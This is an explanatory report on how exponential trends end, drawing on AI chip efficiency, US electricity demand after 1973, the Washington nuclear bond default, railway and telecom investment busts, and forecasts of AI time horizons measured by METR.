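Dally calculated that the peak speed of Nvidia's chips on AI tasks rose about 5,000-fold from the K20X of 2012 to the B200 of 2024. He had given a similar breakdown up to the H100 a year earlier. Dividing the newer figures by the older ones shows what produced the jump from the H100 to the B200.

| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 | H100 to B200 |
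|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× | 2× |
| More complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× | none |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5× | 3× | 1.2× |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2× | 2× | none |
| More chip area | none | 2× | 2× |
| All together | 1,000× | 4,800× | 4.8× |

Better manufacturing, the part closest to Moore's law, contributed only a factor of 3. Most of the remaining improvement came from sources that run out. Complex instructions helped because a processor uses about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode an instruction, whatever the instruction does. For a single 16-bit multiplication and addition, this overhead is 20 times the energy of the calculation. An instruction that multiplies whole blocks of numbers reduces the overhead to 16 per cent of the calculation's energy, so there is little left to save.

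Shorter numbers help because a multiplier's energy use grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. By Dally's figures, an 8-bit multiplication takes 0.2 picojoules and a 32-bit one takes 3.1. Nvidia has already gone from 32 bits to 4. Only two more halvings are possible, the last of them to 1 bit, which can take just two values. Putting two chips in a product instead of one makes it faster but uses twice as much silicon, so it does little for performance per dollar.

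Dally expected about another tenfold gain in energy efficiency from hardware that uses better number formats, skips more zeros and moves data less. Efficiency had improved 1,250-fold in the previous 12 years, and at that pace a tenfold gain would take less than four years. He expected a further 10- to 100-fold gain from more efficient and more specialised models, but that would be algorithmic progress. *Energy Efficient Computing Systems* (2020) calls the eventual limit an "accelerator wall". Specialising chips makes better use of a given number of transistors, so its returns diminish once that number stops growing.

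So far, chips' performance per dollar has kept improving. Epoch AI found that it rose by 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Epoch AI measures performance by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits per operation, so a chip doesn't score higher for doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long. On this measure, Nvidia's GB300 has 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016 at 5.5 times the price. That is 37 times the performance per dollar, which over nine years is also an improvement of 49 per cent a year.

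Lower profit margins could also give buyers more performance per dollar. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google pays close to the cost of production while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's large margin. Competition could narrow that gap, but this would be a one-time gain.

### A slow fade, partly offset

Whether Moore's law has ended depends on the measure. The cost per transistor levelled off around 2012 and density growth began to slow around 2020, but transistor counts are still rising because manufacturers join chips together. Density is heading for a plateau, with no sign of a collapse. The decline has been more gradual than that of clock speeds, which stalled within about three years, and has given designers time to adapt.

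For AI, specialised chips have so far made up for the whole slowdown in Moore's law, since an improvement of 49 per cent a year is faster than the 41 per cent implied by a doubling every two years. They have made up for very little of it for serial programs. Even for AI, the gains from specialised chips may not last as long as Moore's law did, because they come largely from savings that designers can make only once, whereas Moore's law relied for decades on repeatedly shrinking transistors.

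If manufacturing were the only remaining source of improvement, its threefold gain in 12 years would amount to about 10 per cent a year, before any rise in wafer prices. With flat spending, a stock of chips that had just tripled would then grow by 73, 47 and 35 per cent in the next three years, instead of 99, 74 and 63 per cent at the current rate of improvement. *Trends in Processor Architecture* argued that if transistors stopped shrinking completely, manufacturers would replace their equipment less often and could sell chips more cheaply, which could partly offset the slowdown.

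## What happened when energy use stopped growing exponentially?

US electricity use stopped growing at its old rate after 1973 because customers bought far less than expected. Utilities could have supplied more, so the cause was not a technical limit like those that clock speeds and chip density ran into. The economy kept growing, but utilities that had built for the old trend lost billions of dollars.

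### Energy per dollar

Energy intensity is the energy an economy uses per unit of output, usually per dollar of inflation-adjusted gross domestic product (GDP). Total energy use is intensity times output, so it can rise while intensity falls. In the United States, intensity fell by 1.6 per cent a year from 1949 to 2025, according to EPRINC's *U.S. Energy Intensity 1949-2025*, which uses official energy and GDP data. By 2025, a dollar of output took 30 per cent as much energy as in 1949, but the economy was 9.5 times as large, so total energy use had nearly tripled.

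The world uses about 30 per cent less energy per unit of output than in 2000, according to the *State of Energy Policy 2026* (2026) from the International Energy Agency (IEA). That is an average decline of 1.4 per cent a year. The IEA's *Energy Efficiency 2025* (2025) gives a decline of about 1 per cent in 2024 and a preliminary 1.8 per cent in 2025.

### Energy per computation

The energy a computer needs for each calculation has fallen much faster. In 2011 the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and three colleagues found that the number of computations a machine running at full output could do per kilowatt-hour had doubled every 1.6 years since the 1940s, a trend now known as Koomey's law. Koomey and AMD's Sam Naffziger wrote in Electronic Design that efficiency had improved more than ten-billion-fold by 2000.

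Growth in the energy efficiency of computing then slowed. Koomey, in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, reports that a second look at the data showed a doubling time of 2.6 years after 2000. The end of Dennard scaling caused the slowdown and also stalled clock speeds. Over ten years, efficiency improves 76-fold with a doubling time of 1.6 years, but only 14-fold with one of 2.6 years.

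AI chips have done better than either. Bill Dally's estimate that Nvidia's chips became 1,250 times as energy-efficient between 2012 and 2024 implies a doubling every 14 months. But much of this came from calculating with numbers that have fewer bits. If that change improved efficiency by a factor of 32, as it did speed, everything else improved efficiency by a factor of 39. That is a doubling every 2.3 years, only a little faster than Koomey's rate for ordinary computers since 2000.

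Better efficiency does not reduce total energy use if people compute much more. The world's 8-bit computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the energy per operation fell at Koomey's later rate, the chips would still need twice as much electricity at the end of that year. In the US economy after 1973, by contrast, efficiency improved almost as fast as output grew.

### The break of 1973

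US electricity demand grew by 7.1 per cent a year from 1960 to 1972, fast enough to double every ten years. From 1973 to 1982 it grew by only 2.6 per cent a year, a rate at which it would take 27 years to double. Both figures come from *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

US energy use never returned to its old growth rate. Koomey's *Our latest summary and graphs about US energy, electricity, and GDP* covers 1950 to 2025. Before 1973, total energy use rose so closely in step with GDP that observers spoke of an "ironclad link", and electricity use rose even faster. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, total energy use stayed roughly flat while GDP kept growing. Electricity use grew at about the same rate as GDP until the mid-1990s, then more slowly, and did not grow from 2018 to 2023. It rose by 2.1 per cent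 in 2024 and 2.4 per cent in 2025, partly because of new data centres. Electricity use therefore took 45 years and two slowdowns to go from exponential growth to a plateau, which may already be over.

### Why demand slowed

Electricity prices rose first, after falling for 20 years. From 1970 to 1982, the average price rose by about 4 per cent a year above inflation, or 60 per cent in all, mainly because fuel costs grew from 15 per cent of utilities' revenue in 1967 to 33 per cent in 1979.

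High prices cannot fully explain the slowdown, because growth stayed slow after prices fell again. By 1994 electricity cost less in real terms than it had 30 years earlier, according to the National Renewable Energy Laboratory's *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*. But the energy savings that had begun during the oil crisis continued. The government had set efficiency standards for appliances, builders and manufacturers had cut waste, and utilities were offering customers incentives to use less. Equipment designed when power was expensive, such as refrigerators, also stayed efficient after the price dropped.

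Saturation probably contributed too. In the 1960s, electricity use grew about twice as fast as the economy because homes and businesses were still switching to electricity. This kind of growth fades as fewer households are left to buy their first air conditioner.

The US economy also came to use less energy per dollar of GDP. From 1980 to 2014 energy use rose by 26 per cent while GDP rose by 149 per cent, according to *What is energy intensity, and how does it relate to energy efficiency?* (American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy, ACEEE, 2015). At its 1980 energy intensity, the 2014 economy would have needed twice as much energy as it used. ACHR News' *US Energy Intensity Has Decreased by 50 Percent Since 1980* reports that ACEEE attributed about 60 per cent of the improvement to efficiency and 40 per cent to structural change. The structural change is a less certain gain for the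 world, since a country that imports steel instead of making it lowers its own energy intensity without necessarily saving any energy.

The substitution was almost complete. Energy use grew very little between 1980 and 2014, yet GDP grew by 2.7 per cent a year, only slightly below the average of 3.0 per cent for 1949 to 2025.

### A decade of forecasts that were too high

Utilities were slow to accept that the trend had broken. The table shows the annual percentage growth in demand that they forecast through their regional councils and the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC). The regional figures are for peak summer demand and come from the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983). The national figures come from NREL. Forecasts starting in 1972 and 1975 cover six years, and later ones cover ten.

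| First year of forecast | Southeast | Northeast | West | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 10.8 | 8.3 | 7.3 | – |
| 1975 | 8.7 | 5.5 | 6.6 | – |
| 1977 | 6.7 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| 1979 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| 1981 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 1982 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

In 1984, 11 years after the break, the national forecast for growth in demand finally fell below the average of 2.6 per cent a year from 1973 to 1982. The forecasters then cut it too far. Demand grew by about 3 per cent a year in the 1980s, but by 1989 they expected only 1.9 per cent, and they had to raise their forecast slightly.

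On a single chart, NERC's forecasts spread out like a fan because each year's forecast rises less steeply than the one before. In *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future*, Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989) asked whether forecasters should have seen the slowdown coming and compared NERC's projections with those of simple statistical models. The repeated cuts were themselves a warning, because forecasters who use new information well should raise their forecasts about as often as they lower them. A long run of cuts suggests that the next forecast will be lower too.

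Most utilities in the early 1970s forecast electricity demand by extending past trends, without allowing for prices or economic growth. A later study, *NERC summary load forecasts*, attributed the errors in projections from 1974 to 1983 to an unexpected economic slowdown and a failure to foresee how long high prices would last or how strongly customers would react to them. Better methods spread slowly, and *Analysis of Electric Utility Load Forecasting*, a 1983 report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that many small utilities still relied on trends and that most utilities left conservation out of their forecasts.

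Utilities also made higher forecasts out of caution. They had a legal duty to serve their customers, and a large power plant took many years to build. A utility that waited to see whether slow growth was only a temporary effect of the oil crisis risked running short of power.

### Why slower growth ruined the builders

Suppose a utility has 100 power plants and plans ten years ahead. If demand grows by 7.1 per cent a year, it will need 199 plants by then, so it has 99 more planned or under construction. If growth drops to 2.6 per cent, it will need only 129, so 70 of the 99 new plants are surplus. Customers still use more electricity every year, but the utility has no reason to order another plant for a long time. Slower growth in demand can therefore cause a collapse in orders for the companies that build capacity.

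The US nuclear industry collapsed. By the end of 1982, utilities had cancelled 100 reactors, 45 per cent of the nuclear capacity they had ever ordered, after spending about $10 billion on them. They had cancelled or indefinitely deferred every reactor ordered since 1975. Even so, the country's total generating capacity grew by almost 50 per cent between 1973 and 1982. Spare capacity rose from 21 per cent of peak demand to about 37 per cent, then fell to 33 per cent.

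Weak demand was only one cause of the cancellations. Utilities cited lower demand forecasts for 52 of the 100, trouble raising money for 44 and regulation for 38, often in combination. The real cost of a new reactor had also risen more than fivefold since 1971, compared with about threefold for a coal plant. These problems made each other worse. A utility that badly needed the power might have accepted the higher cost, and one that could borrow cheaply might have finished the plant and waited for demand to catch up.

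Most utilities survived because regulators usually let them pass most of their losses on to customers and taxpayers. The Washington Public Power Supply System could not do this for two of its reactors.

### The Washington default

Public utilities in Washington State set up the Supply System in 1957 to build power plants together. By the mid-1970s it planned to build five nuclear reactors. The Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells power from the region's dams, backed the debt for the first three. Eighty-eight local utilities promised in 1976 to pay for the other two, Projects 4 and 5, whether or not they were finished.

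Their forecasts were partly circular, according to a history by the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body. Bonneville made forecasts for many small utilities, the utilities sent them to a regional committee, and the committee reported the total back to Bonneville. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Report on the Investigation in the Matter of Transactions* (1988) found another flaw. When a company was considering several sites for a factory, each local utility might count the whole factory in its own forecast.

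In 1974 the committee forecast that the region would use an average of 19,199 megawatts in 1981–82. Actual use was 15,105 megawatts. The error was more than twice the 1,700 megawatts that Projects 4 and 5 together were likely to produce. The committee lowered its figure in every later forecast, but even the 1981 forecast was 1,000 megawatts too high. The SEC found that prospectuses for the bonds included each new forecast but did not mention that it was lower than the last, or that actual use was lower still.

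Some people in the region forecast better. After a lawsuit by environmentalists, Seattle commissioned a study that allowed for conservation and for customers' response to higher prices. It concluded that the city could do without the two plants, and in July 1976 the city council voted to stay out. That same month, a consultant told Bonneville that conservation could cost as little as one-sixth as much as nuclear power. Bonneville withheld the consultant's study until October, after the 88 utilities had signed.

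The Supply System paid for construction entirely with borrowed money and borrowed more to pay the interest. By its last bond sale for the two plants, in March 1981, 45 cents of every dollar it raised went on interest. By then it had borrowed $2.25 billion, the original estimated cost of both plants, but Project 4 was only 16 per cent complete and Project 5 11 per cent. Two months later the estimate reached almost $12 billion and construction stopped.

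The local utilities had already tried and failed to persuade Bonneville and its industrial customers to share the cost. In June 1983 Washington's Supreme Court ruled that many of the utilities had never had the authority to sign the contracts, and that August the Supply System defaulted on the $2.25 billion, then the largest municipal bond default in US history. The ruling was the immediate cause. If the contracts had held, the utilities' customers would have paid for the plants instead. The bondholders eventually recovered about 10 cents on the dollar, according to The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS*.

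Bonneville's customers still had to pay for the first three reactors. Bonneville raised its rates more than sixfold between 1979 and 1983, largely to cover the reactors' costs, and the higher rates gave people another reason to use less electricity. The Supply System finished only one of the three, and in 2020 customers were still paying $87 million a year for the other two.

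## When has rapidly growing investment collapsed, and what was left?

Investment in British railways fell by 78 per cent between 1847 and 1852, and US telecom companies cut their capital spending by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2002. Both industries had built for more paying customers than they got, much as US utilities did in the 1970s. But rail and internet traffic kept growing, and later owners often bought the networks cheaply. Funding for AI research also fell in the 1970s and late 1980s, though for reasons other than overbuilding. AI chips would survive a bust less well than railway track did, because they lose their value within a few years.

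### How a slowdown becomes a collapse

Investment in new capacity depends on how fast output is growing, not on its level. Economists call this the accelerator. Suppose an industry needs capacity equal to twice its annual output, and that the capacity never wears out. When output grows by 20 per cent, from 100 to 120, the industry must add 40 units of capacity. If output then grows by 10 per cent, to 132, it needs only 24 more. Investment has fallen by 40 per cent although output is still rising. Suppliers who expected another year of 20 per cent growth had planned to sell 48 units, and they sell half that number.

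Lead times delay the fall and make it worse. In the last column of the table, capacity takes two years to build, so when growth slows in year 2, builders have already ordered enough capacity for 20 per cent growth in years 2 and 3.

| Year | Output | Capacity needed | Added if builders adjust at once | Added if building takes two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 240 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 132 | 264 | 24 | 48 |
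| 3 | 145 | 290 | 26 | 58 |
| 4 | 160 | 319 | 29 | 0 |
| 5 | 176 | 351 | 32 | 6 |

With the delay, investment rises for two years after demand has slowed, then stops completely.

How companies finance construction can make the fall even steeper. A company that sells shares to pay for it depends on a share price based on expected growth, and that price can drop as soon as investors doubt the forecast. A company that borrows owes interest whether or not customers arrive, so a slowdown that would otherwise only have reduced its profits can bankrupt it.

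Companies may also build too much even when they forecast demand correctly. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models a boom as a race in which the winner takes most of the market. In the model, each company invests partly to win customers from its rivals, which gains the industry as a whole nothing, so together they invest more than the technology's benefits to society justify.

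### British railways in the 1840s

Railway investment doubled about once a year from 1844 to 1847, when it reached 7.3 per cent of Britain's GDP. The figures in the table come from *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010).

| Year | Investment (£ million) | Miles in service | Revenue (£ million) | Revenue per mile (£) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 5.0 | 2,148 | 5.0 | 2,328 |
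| 1845 | 13.1 | 2,441 | 6.1 | 2,499 |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 3,945 | 8.4 | 2,129 |
| 1848 | 33.1 | 5,345 | 9.8 | 1,833 |
| 1850 | 13.1 | 6,621 | 12.7 | 1,918 |
| 1852 | 9.7 | 7,336 | 15.0 | 2,045 |
| 1856 | 9.0 | 8,707 | 22.0 | 2,527 |
| 1860 | 10.9 | 10,433 | 26.4 | 2,530 |

Nearly all the money came from private individuals, among them Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) explains that they paid in instalments. An investor might put down £1 for a £20 share and owe the rest whenever the company "called" for it during construction, so people could commit to paying far more than they had.

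Railway share prices fell sharply in October 1845. Investors were already selling shares to meet calls for further instalments on their holdings when news of the Irish potato blight arrived, and a few days later the Bank of England raised interest rates by half a percentage point. Shares in the Great Western, Britain's largest railway, fell to 40 per cent below their August peak, according to the asset manager Winton (2018). By the end of 1849 the best-known index of railway shares had lost 64 per cent.

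But spending on construction kept rising until 1847. Parliament had to approve every line, and work usually began about a year later and took several more years. Parliament approved 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, but only 8 in 1850. Shareholders kept paying for lines they no longer believed in, because a finished railway would earn at least a small return and an abandoned one would earn nothing. Even so, companies built only about half of the 8,000 miles Parliament approved during the boom. By 1860, annual investment had still not recovered to a third of its peak.

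The new railway lines cost more to build and run, and attracted less traffic, than their promoters had forecast. Revenue per mile fell by 27 per cent between 1845 and 1848. Investors had hoped for dividends of 10 per cent, but by one estimate they received an average of 2.8 per cent from 1849 to 1858, slightly less than government bonds paid.

Odlyzko argues that investors could have known this, since reliable data already showed that demand would be too low. The website *Railway Mania* blames investors' hope that a recent improvement in railway profits would last, and the economic downturn that followed. The two explanations are compatible, because investors could point to a recent success. An earlier railway boom, in the 1830s, had also ended in a crash in share prices, but construction continued and the finished lines paid well. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) calls it a wildly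 speculative but profitable mania. Spending can collapse even when the investment was worthwhile, since annual investment still fell by 56 per cent after that boom, from £11.0 million in 1839 to £4.8 million in 1843.

The bust of the late 1840s barely affected railway traffic. Railway revenue rose every year until 1858, and investors who bought shares at the end of 1849 got a claim on that revenue for little more than a third of the 1845 price.

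### Telecom networks, 1996 to 2002

Capital spending by publicly traded US telecom companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002, according to Doms, in *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*. Spending grew by an average of 21 per cent a year before the peak, far slower than in the railway boom. The peak was also much smaller relative to the economy, at a little over 1 per cent of 2003 GDP. This share is calculated from Pociask (2004), *A Failure to Communicate*, which put the industry's 2003 output at $241 billion, or 2.2 per cent of GDP. Much of the money was borrowed, with US telecom companies taking on more than $320 billion of debt between 1999 and 2001.

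The telecom boom began after the Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local markets to new competitors, while optical equipment was improving quickly. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) points out that these changes made demand very hard to forecast. The head of one network builder, Level 3, said that internet traffic would double every three to four months, or grow 8- to 16-fold a year. It was actually doubling about once a year.

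Better equipment made the surplus larger. Between 1996 and 2000, companies extended the country's fibre routes from 143,000 to 320,000 miles, while the most a single fibre could carry with the best equipment rose 20-fold, from 20 to 400 gigabits a second. Traffic that doubles every year grows 16-fold in four years, so in principle the companies could have carried it by installing the new equipment on their existing routes. With the new routes as well, potential capacity grew about 45-fold.

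*Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* disputes that companies physically built too much. Many of them leased or swapped fibre with one another, so their mileage totals overlapped, and the paper finds excess only in these shared miles. But it measures route miles, which don't capture the 20-fold gain in what each fibre could carry. Some duplication within cities was physical. Gerena, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, quotes a consultant who remembers companies in Washington, D.C., laying fibre next to what others had buried a month before. The mayor imposed a moratorium on digging trenches.

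Global Crossing, which laid a transatlantic cable, went bankrupt even though it had forecast traffic well. Odlyzko (2023), in a post on a mailing list for network engineers, recalls that its business plan assumed demand would double every year. The company also wrongly assumed that rivals would struggle to obtain undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits. Many rivals entered the market because they believed much higher forecasts of demand.

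Investors grew pessimistic during 2000 and 2001 as traffic fell short of expectations, without a single trigger like the events of October 1845. The new local carriers cut their capital spending by nearly 80 per cent in two years. The OECD's *After the telecommunications bubble* found that the restructuring had little effect on the wider economy but a severe one on equipment suppliers, as the accelerator would predict. Outside telecoms, the downturn was more an interruption than a collapse, since total US business spending on information technology fell by 17 per cent in 2001 but grew by 15.5 per cent in 2003.

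Caslon cites an OECD estimate that US companies sold over $30 billion of international networks to foreign buyers for $4 billion between 2000 and 2004. Owners who had paid so little could offer low prices and still make money.

The fibre itself may have been less useful than people often assume. Odlyzko's impression is that much of the fibre from around 2000 never carried any traffic because better fibre came on the market, though he asked other engineers for hard data on this. But carriers had often buried four conduits and filled only one. In at least some cases, they later ran the newer fibre through the empty ones without digging up the streets again.

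### Two falls in AI research funding

Funding for AI fell during two periods known as AI winters, from about 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993. The money involved, at first research budgets and later also sales in a small industry, was too little to matter to national output. Much of it came from governments, above all from DARPA, the US military's research agency.

Funding for AI research fell in the 1970s because sponsors were disappointed with the results. According to the encyclopedia article *AI winter*, DARPA grew frustrated with a speech-recognition programme at Carnegie Mellon University and cut its support for academic AI research in 1973 and 1974. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on the field in 1973. The government then stopped funding most AI research at universities, according to EA Forum's *AI winter*.

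The fall in AI investment in the late 1980s began with the market for Lisp machines, computers designed for the programming language that many AI researchers used. Sales collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose computers could do the same work. A year later the Strategic Computing Initiative, a US military programme, cancelled its new spending on AI. By the early 1990s businesses were also turning away from expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists.

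The accelerator explains little of this, because sponsors had paid for research in the hope of a breakthrough, and a few officials could end the funding when none came. Investors could similarly lose confidence in AI companies if new models stopped improving, even if customers kept using the existing ones.

Lisp machines lost most of their value, but ideas can survive a bust even if nobody spends money maintaining them. Most researchers had abandoned neural networks, the basis of today's models, by about 1970, and large-scale funding for them didn't begin until around 2012.

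### How often booms end in a bust

*What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) found that three out of four technology booms that required a physical build-out ended in a bust. It covers about 200 such booms over three centuries, from bicycles to nuclear power. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58 per cent within three years of their peak.

This is a useful but rough starting estimate for AI. It depends on which episodes count as booms, and construction can continue for years after share prices fall, as it did in both railway booms. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) also reports that AI companies have begun to rely more on debt. However, Warren and Gildea note that buyers can still cut undelivered chip orders, which would reduce the surplus but make spending fall sooner than it did on the railways.

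### Would AI chips outlast a bust?

Revenue per mile on Britain's railways did not return to its 1845 level until 1856. The track could wait 11 years for its traffic, but a chip cannot. Doms explains why with a formula for the yearly cost of using a piece of equipment:

cost = p × (i + δ − π)

Here p is the purchase price, i the interest rate, δ the share of value lost through ageing and π the yearly change in the price of new equipment. For computers π is negative, which raises the cost. If new computers become 20 per cent cheaper in a year, a $1,000 machine loses $200 of its value even if it is never used.

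AI chips lose value faster than that. Their performance per dollar has recently improved by 49 per cent a year. At that rate, a chip that sits idle for three years would lose 70 per cent of its value relative to new ones. It would lose 55 per cent at the long-run rate of 30 per cent a year.

The owner bears this loss, but the chip still performs as many operations as before. Whether anyone keeps it running depends mostly on running costs. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $8.5 billion a year, of which running costs are only $0.9 billion. A buyer who paid 13 cents on the dollar for a nearly new data centre, the price of those international telecom networks, would have total costs of about $1.9 billion a year and could rent out computing power at less than a quarter of the original price without losing money.

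Owners may also keep chips for longer after a bust. Doms describes an argument that companies replace computers sooner when prices fall quickly, because they would rather buy a new machine than maintain an old one. For this reason, companies may have replaced personal computers sooner in the late 1990s and kept them for longer afterwards, although Doms found the effect extremely hard to measure.

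Eventually, though, old chips need replacing. The table starts with a stock of chips that has just tripled to 3 units, 2 of them bought in the past year, and each chip lasts five years. Spending then drops immediately by 78 per cent, the same as the total fall in railway investment, and stays at that level.

| Years after the cut | Stock if chips stop improving | If they improve 10% a year | If they improve 30% a year |
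|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 5.2 |

Total computing capacity would keep rising for at least three years after the cut, then fall once the large purchases from the end of the boom wore out. If chips did not improve, almost half of the peak capacity would be gone by year 5. If chips improved by 10 per cent a year, roughly what better manufacturing alone has contributed, capacity in year 5 would be back to its level before the cut. If they kept improving by 30 per cent a year, it would still be 72 per cent above that level. But that rate might not last through a bust, since chip designers pay for research out of sales.

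The buildings, grid connections and cooling systems would probably last longest. A company that bought an empty data centre cheaply could install new chips without replacing much of the rest, just as carriers ran new fibre through old conduits.

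## Can past data show when an exponential will end?

Past data seldom show when an exponential trend will end, because a trend with a ceiling looks almost the same as one without until shortly before it flattens. In February 2026, three researchers fitted an S-curve to the best-known measure of AI capabilities and concluded that growth had passed its inflection point in June 2025. Within weeks, a new model scored more than three times the ceiling their curve implied. Even a rough estimate of what limits a trend usually gives better warning of its end than a curve that closely fits past data.

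### How a nearby ceiling stays hidden

When a quantity growing logistically reaches a tenth of its ceiling, it still grows at 90 per cent of its original rate, but it is only 3.2 of its original doubling times from the inflection point at half the ceiling. Over that period, the ratio of the level reached to the distance left grows exponentially from 1/9 to 1. If the original doubling time was nine months, the inflection point is about 29 months away.

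The table compares three quantities that have all reached a level of 1 today and all started out doubling every nine months.

| Ceiling | Growth over the past year | Level in 3 years | Level in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.37-fold | 6.4 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 2.50-fold | 13.9 | 51 |
| None | 2.52-fold | 16 | 102 |

Forecasts with a ceiling of 10 and with no ceiling differ by a factor of 11 five years ahead, but to tell the two cases apart now, an analyst would have to measure the past year's growth to within about 6 per cent. Few data series on AI are that accurate. Epoch AI's chip totals, for example, could be off by a factor of 1.5 either way, though such an error distorts the growth rate only if it varies from year to year.

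Waiting for clearer data leaves little time to prepare for the end of exponential growth. At the inflection point the growth rate has halved, which is hard to miss, but the quantity can only double once more. A large data centre takes about two years to build, so a company that ordered one when the quantity was at a tenth of its ceiling would open it about five months before the inflection point.

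### An inflection point in June 2025?

The most closely watched series on AI capabilities comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR runs each model on a set of software tasks and fits the formula

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

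Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the time horizon. This S-curve describes one model on tasks of different lengths and doesn't show how h changes from one model to the next. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that h had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

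Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, disputed that the trend was exponential. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time-horizon estimates for 15 leading models by release date, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025. METR had also tried a logistic curve, but put the inflection point far in the future.

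A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. In mid-2025, METR estimated that the best models had time horizons of about 100 minutes, so the fitted curve implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason for a slowdown. They split a model's capability into two parts, which multiply each other:

h = A × B(t) × (1 + C × R(t))

B is the capability of the base model, R is the gain from training it to reason step by step before it answers, and A and C are constants. R applies only to models with that training. In the preferred version, B and R each follow a logistic curve. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning.

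The product of several logistic curves can look exponential for a long time. Suppose k equally steep curves have inflection points spread out over time. Early on, each grows like e^t, so their product grows like e^(kt). The growth rate starts at k and falls by 1 each time a curve levels off, until the last one flattens and growth stops. Ge and colleagues proved a version of this result. It implies that for exponential growth to continue, a new breakthrough has to arrive before the old ones run out, which is similar to the argument about jumping between technologies in the history of computing.

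Their evidence for the model was how closely it fitted METR's estimates. The table gives each curve's mean squared error and its square root, a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| One logistic curve | 27 | 5 |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Base and reasoning, flexible curves | 512 | 23 |
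| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 |

These errors are weak evidence of which curve forecasts best. The researchers measured them on the same 15 models they had used to fit the curves, and a curve with more adjustable parameters can fit any set of points more closely. The single logistic curve also had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to minimise this same error, whereas METR fitted its exponential to minimise the error in the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledged both problems and presented their model as a plausible alternative, without claiming to have ruled out exponential growth.

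Measuring errors in raw minutes makes the fit depend almost entirely on the last few models. If a curve misses GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 173 minutes by 10 per cent, the squared error is about 300. If it gives GPT-4 twice its true horizon of 5.4 minutes, the squared error is only 29. The horizons of the last few models rose by similar numbers of minutes and so lie near a straight line, but in percentage terms their growth was speeding up. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, the horizon grew from 56 to 173 minutes, doubling about every five and a half months.

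### What happened to the forecast

The next models went far above the curve. The table shows METR's estimates in hours. The figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max comes from METR's original set of tasks, and the later figures come from an enlarged set.

| Model | Added to METR's chart | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.9 | 1.4–6.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5.3 | 2.8–12.2 |
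| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 | 5.3–66 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 | 8.5–55 |

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figure for Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the one for Mythos Preview. The figure for Opus 4.6 is 3.6 times the implied ceiling of 200 minutes. The change of tasks explains only part of this gap. It raised GPT-5's figure by 55 per cent, the largest increase for any model, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage would bring it to only 5.2 hours.

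The model with separate curves for base and reasoning held up a little longer, because it stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

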